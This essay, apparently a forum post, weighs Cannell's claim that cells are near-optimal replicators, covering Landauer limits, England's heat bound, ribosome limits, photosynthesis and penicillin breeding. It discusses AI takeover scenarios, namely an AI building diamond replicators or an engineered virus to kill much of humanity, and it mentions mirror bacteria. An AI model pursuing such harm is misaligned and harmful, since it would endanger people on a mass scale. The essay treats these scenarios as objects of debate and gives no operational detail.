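An AI that waited years for molecular machines might gain little from them if Cannell is right about cells. He writes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that cells use close to the least possible energy to copy their DNA and to rearrange matter in general. He considers energy efficiency the main constraint on machines that copy themselves, and concludes that no superintelligence will build replicators much more energy-efficient than life "unless/until they can rewrite the laws of physics". In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he adds that the nanotechnology most likely to work would closely resemble biology, and calls cells "pareto optimal nanobots".

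Calling cells "Pareto optimal" is a stronger claim than calling them "energy-efficient", because it covers all of a cell's qualities at once. A LessWrong reader questioned this claim in *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* Cannell replied in the comments that if he were wrong, it should be possible to build an artificial cell that does everything natural cells do but copies itself much faster and on much less energy. He calls this strong nanotechnology and regards anything less as bioengineering under another name.

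He also explained there why he applies the Landauer limit to construction as well as computing. The parts of a new cell start out scattered at random, and putting them into a definite order lowers their entropy, as erasing a bit does. Reversible computing cannot avoid this limit, because a replicator has to make something that was not there before.

### The energy to add one letter

Cells are most efficient at making ATP, their fuel. A 1998 experiment in Japan supports Yudkowsky's figure of nearly 100 per cent efficiency for half of the enzyme ATP synthase. The researchers ran that half in reverse, using ATP to turn a tiny filament in water, and the work it did against the drag nearly equalled the energy in the ATP. But this figure doesn't measure how much a cell gets done with each ATP.

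Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life*, compared the energy cells use to build proteins and copy DNA with the theoretical minimum. They treated a protein as a string of amino acids of 20 kinds. Picking the right one out of 20 equally common kinds reduces the possibilities from 20 to one, so by Landauer's reasoning it takes at least kT ln 20, or 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A ribosome uses 4 ATP per amino acid, or 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 26 times the minimum. DNA has four letters, so copying a letter takes at least kT ln 4. Cells use 12 ATP per letter, which is 165 times the minimum.

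These ratios depend on what the minimum covers and what the cell's bill includes.

| Job | What the minimum covers | Minimum | The cell uses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an amino acid | Choosing 1 of 20 | 3 kT | 77 kT | 26 |
| Add an amino acid | Choosing it and fixing it in place | 15 kT | 77 kT | 5 |
| Copy a DNA letter | Choosing 1 of 4 | 1.4 kT | 230 kT | 165 |
| Copy a DNA letter, counting only the joining step | Choosing 1 of 4 | 1.4 kT | 38 kT | 28 |

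The second row also counts the freedom of movement that an amino acid loses when it joins a folded protein. Kempes and colleagues warn that their main estimate ignores this. The physicist Jeremy England roughly estimates that the space open to the amino acid shrinks from about 100 cubic nanometres to 0.001, which adds about 12 kT. The last row counts only the two phosphate bonds, worth about 2 ATP, that a cell breaks to attach each DNA letter, so the figure of 12 must include other work.

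Cannell is therefore broadly right about these two jobs. By his standard for practical devices, a reliable bit needs between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt. A ribosome uses about 2 electronvolts, the energy of about four ATP, to choose an amino acid. That choice carries 4.3 bits, so each bit takes about 0.5 electronvolts, which is inside his range. Synapses are far less efficient, at 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the Landauer limit according to estimates cited by Kempes and colleagues.

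A biomedical engineering student who argued with Cannell under the LessWrong question pointed out that "near minimal" still leaves room for roughly a tenfold improvement, but was about 75 per cent confident that nobody could find a way of copying DNA into RNA that used substantially less energy. Kempes and colleagues say their numbers fit the idea that evolution strongly favoured efficient protein-making but don't prove it, and that some other chemistry might come closer to the limit.

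### The heat from a dividing bacterium

A cell does more than write strings. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) estimated the least heat a whole bacterium must give off when it divides. He used a general result that the less likely a process is to run backwards, the more entropy it must produce.

If a bacterium's replication ran backwards, one of the two cells would turn back into the food it came from. England could not calculate the chance of this, but it must be smaller than the chance that all the cell's peptide bonds (the links between amino acids) break by themselves.

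1. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 1.6 billion peptide bonds. One such bond lasts about 600 years in water, and the cell divides in 20 minutes, so the chance that a given bond breaks during one division is about 1 in 16 million.
2. The natural logarithm of 16 million is 16.6, so undoing one cell takes at least 16.6 kT of entropy production for each bond.
3. The other cell would meanwhile keep growing. The likeliest way to end up with one cell is for it to divide and for one of its daughters to fall apart as well, so England doubled the figure.

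This gives a minimum of 33 kT per bond. *E. coli* in a rich broth gives off a measured 220 kT per bond, nearly seven times the minimum. England's preprint had a minimum of 75 kT and a ratio of less than three, but its formula put the number of bonds inside the logarithm, which is a mistake if the bonds break independently. In the published version (England 2013, *Journal of Chemical Physics*), the minimum fell to 42 kT and the ratio rose to a little over five. MIT News reported the ratio as about six.

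The ratio could be off in either direction. England left out how unlikely it is that carbon dioxide turns back into oxygen, so the true minimum is higher and the bacterium is closer to it than the ratio suggests. On the other hand, a cell gives off heat just by staying alive, so a model of chemical synthesis alone may not be enough to describe how a living thing copies itself, according to *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016). The underlying relation looks sound, since *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) also derives it from deterministic motion, whereas England assumed random motion.

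Cannell's second argument compares the energy a cell uses with the information it contains. He took the figures from a 2012 paper by Cavin, Lugli and Zhirnov, which he also used for his model of wires. It gives *E. coli* a power of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ watts and 40 minutes to divide, which is enough energy to erase at most about 10¹¹ bits, and it estimates that the cell contains about that many. A commenter found this absurd, because the estimate specifies the position of every atom, while a working bacterium only needs the right molecules in roughly the right places. Cannell accepted that the count was too high, perhaps by a factor of a few or of ten. The result depends heavily on what is counted. The sequences of all the cell's proteins come to about 7 billion bits, which would mean the cell uses 17 times the minimum energy. Its DNA holds only 9 million bits, which would mean it uses more than 10,000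 times the minimum. England's method is better because it doesn't require deciding how much detail a bacterium needs.

### Tougher and faster replicators

England's minimum heat applies to a machine with a bacterium's materials and speed. The minimum is higher for a machine that is equally fast but less likely to fall apart. He illustrated this with a small RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour by forming a single bond. The bond lasts about four years, so the minimum is 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction gives off about 10. The same bond in DNA lasts some 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, so the reaction does not give off enough heat to copy DNA at that speed.

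This helps Cannell against anyone who expects a replicator made of something like diamond to save energy. If it copied itself as fast as a bacterium, it would have to give off more heat per bond than England's minimum for protein. But the minimum grows only with the logarithm of durability. Making the bonds last a million times longer adds 28 kT per bond, which raises the minimum to 70 kT, less than a third of the heat *E. coli* gives off per bond.

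Likewise, a bacterium that divided in one second would have a minimum heat output of about 56 kT per bond, only 14 kT more than one that takes 20 minutes. According to MIT News, England concluded that bacteria could grow dramatically faster without breaking the second law, but he thought they were unlikely to evolve the fastest possible growth because they have many other things to do. So although the calculation puts cells within a factor of six of the limit on heat, it puts them far from any known thermodynamic limit on speed.

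### What limits a bacterium's growth?

One division of *E. coli* releases 1.6 billion × 220 kT of heat, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ joules. Over 20 minutes, that is a little more than a trillionth of a watt. Joining amino acids accounts for about a third of the heat. Copying the DNA, which has 9.2 million letters counting both strands, accounts for less than 1 per cent, even at 12 ATP per letter, so a superintelligence that found a way to copy DNA without using energy would barely reduce the total.

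In a rich broth, energy and raw materials are plentiful, and the cell's machinery limits how fast it grows. To join 1.6 billion amino acids in 20 minutes, with each ribosome adding about 20 a second, a cell needs around 67,000 ribosomes, roughly the number in a fast-growing *E. coli*. Ribosomes also have to make the proteins for new ribosomes. Each new ribosome needs about 7,500 amino acids, which take an existing ribosome about six minutes to join. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, one of the fastest growers known, doubles in just under ten minutes. Kempes and colleagues describe a "ribosome catastrophe" in the largest bacteria, at the point where the growth rate would require more ribosomes than fit in the cell.

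A replicator with a faster assembler could therefore outgrow bacteria without being more energy-efficient. Drexler and his critics disagreed about whether anyone can build such an assembler, and England's bound does not settle the question.

Outside the laboratory, food usually limits growth. If one bacterium and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Kempes and colleagues note that much of the planet's living matter grows at rates close to zero. Energy efficiency determines how many copies a given amount of food can support. But a replicator that needed a tenth of the energy would make only ten times as many copies, or a little over three extra doublings, and only if it did not run out of nitrogen, phosphorus or iron first.

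Energy per copy can also depend on how long the parts last. Kempes and colleagues found that the smallest bacteria use over ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest, because their ribosomes mostly make replacements for damaged proteins. Parts that did not wear out would eliminate this extra energy use, but they would save little in large cells, whose energy use per amino acid is already close to that of the ribosome itself.

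### Solar cells and algae

Cannell's other evidence from biology concerns sunlight. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* compares the best research solar cells, which are 47.6 per cent efficient, with an experiment on the green alga *Chlorella*, which reached 46.8 per cent. He says both are probably impractical. The solar figure comes from a four-layer cell under sunlight concentrated more than 600 times.

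The 46.8 per cent figure for algae can't be the share of light energy that ended up as new algae. An alga needs at least eight photons to turn one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar. Eight moles of red photons carry about 1,400 kilojoules, and the sugar made from one mole of carbon dioxide stores about 480, so an alga could store at most 34 per cent of the light energy, even under ideal red light. Under sunlight, half of which is infrared that algae can't use, the usual theoretical maximum is 8 to 10 per cent. The figure must therefore leave out part of the process or include energy that the algae got from something other than light.

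Measured growth is much lower. BioNumbers' *Biomass yield on photons determined in continuous cultivations* gives 0.75 grams of dry *Chlorella* per mole of photons. At about 22 kilojoules per gram, that is roughly 8 per cent of the energy in visible light and between 3 and 4 per cent of the energy in sunlight. The best crops store 2 to 4 per cent of the sunlight they receive in a growing season, and most store less than 1 per cent over a year. Cannell's footnote makes a fairer comparison, between an ordinary solar panel at about 20 per cent and the first stage of photosynthesis, before the plant makes sugar, at 28 per cent. But a replicator also needs energy for the later stages.

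Some of the waste comes from competition. In a dense culture, algae near the surface absorb more light than they can use and lose the excess as heat, while those below are short of light. Zhou et al. (2015) report that strains with smaller light-collecting antennae can use light better, because more of it reaches the cells underneath. An alga with large antennae benefits from shading its neighbours, so evolution can favour large antennae even though they slow the growth of the whole culture.

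Engineers have already improved on natural photosynthesis in two ways. Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, often binds oxygen instead, which creates a by-product that plants must process. In 2019 researchers gave tobacco plants a way to do this using less energy, and the plants produced about 40 per cent more biomass in the field. In 2016 a team at Harvard fed bacteria hydrogen made by splitting water with electricity, and calculated that with ordinary solar panels the system would store about 10 per cent of the energy in sunlight as biomass.

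Photosynthesis is the clearest exception to Cannell's claim. A square metre of ground receives about 17 megajoules of sunlight a day on average, enough to make about 8 grams of dry biomass at 1 per cent efficiency or 80 grams at 10 per cent. Yudkowsky's imagined diamond bacteria run on sunlight, so they would compete with plants and algae at converting sunlight into useful energy, which engineers can do much more efficiently.

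### Efficient at what?

Life may be much further from the physical limits on other qualities of a replicator than on energy per copy. No known organism makes steel or grows above about 122 °C, while some electronics work at several hundred degrees. The comparisons of strength and speed in Drexler's *Nanosystems* also favour designed machines, although nobody has built those machines.

In the LessWrong discussion, Cannell argued that the human uses of biology are irrelevant because his claim concerns only biological goals. The student he was arguing with thought the whole point of nanotechnology was to meet other goals, and gave the example of a microscopic machine that makes biodiesel more efficiently than an engineered bacterium. A wild cell could be the best possible copier of itself and still be many orders of magnitude worse than a designed cell at the job the designed cell was made to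 do.

The history of penicillin supports the student's argument. Industrial strains of mould, in better growing conditions, now produce thousands of times more penicillin per litre than Alexander Fleming's original strain. This increase has nothing to do with their energy use per amino acid. Breeders selected for high penicillin output, which a wild mould gains little from, and there was a great deal of room to improve it.

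If Cannell means only biological goals, his claim is quite plausible, at least for energy. But then it implies little about what an AI could make, because an AI would design for its own purposes. A designer can also move along the Pareto frontier, for example by making a replicator that uses a hundred times more energy than a bacterium but survives heat or can't be eaten by anything.

### Would a dangerous organism need to be more efficient?

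In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell argues that an AI would struggle to kill much of humanity with an engineered virus, both because biology is already extremely efficient and because ordinary progress in AI makes people harder to kill this way every year.

A reader answered that viruses evolve to spread, not to kill people, and that spreading often means keeping the host alive. This is a good reply to Cannell's first reason. If natural selection has brought viruses close to some optimum, it is an optimum for spreading, which tells us little about how harmful a virus could be if someone designed it to do harm. His second reason doesn't depend on efficiency, because it is a forecast about whether defences such as vaccines will improve faster than the means of attack.

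The same reader complained that the paragraph on viruses was a tangent resting on biology that Cannell had not explained. Cannell agreed that it was something of one. He said he had included it because someone brings up superviruses every time he says that nanotechnology can't beat biology on energy, and he pointed out that Yudkowsky's own scenario was about diamond machines. That answer was fair in 2023, but it is weaker now that the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book begins with an engineered virus.

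Past invasions suggest that energy efficiency has little to do with the danger. In the first half of the twentieth century, a fungus from Asia killed several billion American chestnut trees. It used the same basic chemistry as other fungi, but the trees had no previous exposure to it and almost no resistance.

Mirror-image bacteria show how a new organism might be dangerous without being more energy-efficient than existing cells. Most of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms would use the same energy for each genetic letter it copied, because the relevant physics is the same in a mirror. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune systems and predators that keep ordinary ones in check, and recommended that nobody make them. They also thought that building one was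 at least a decade away, and scientists still debate how well it could feed itself outside a laboratory.
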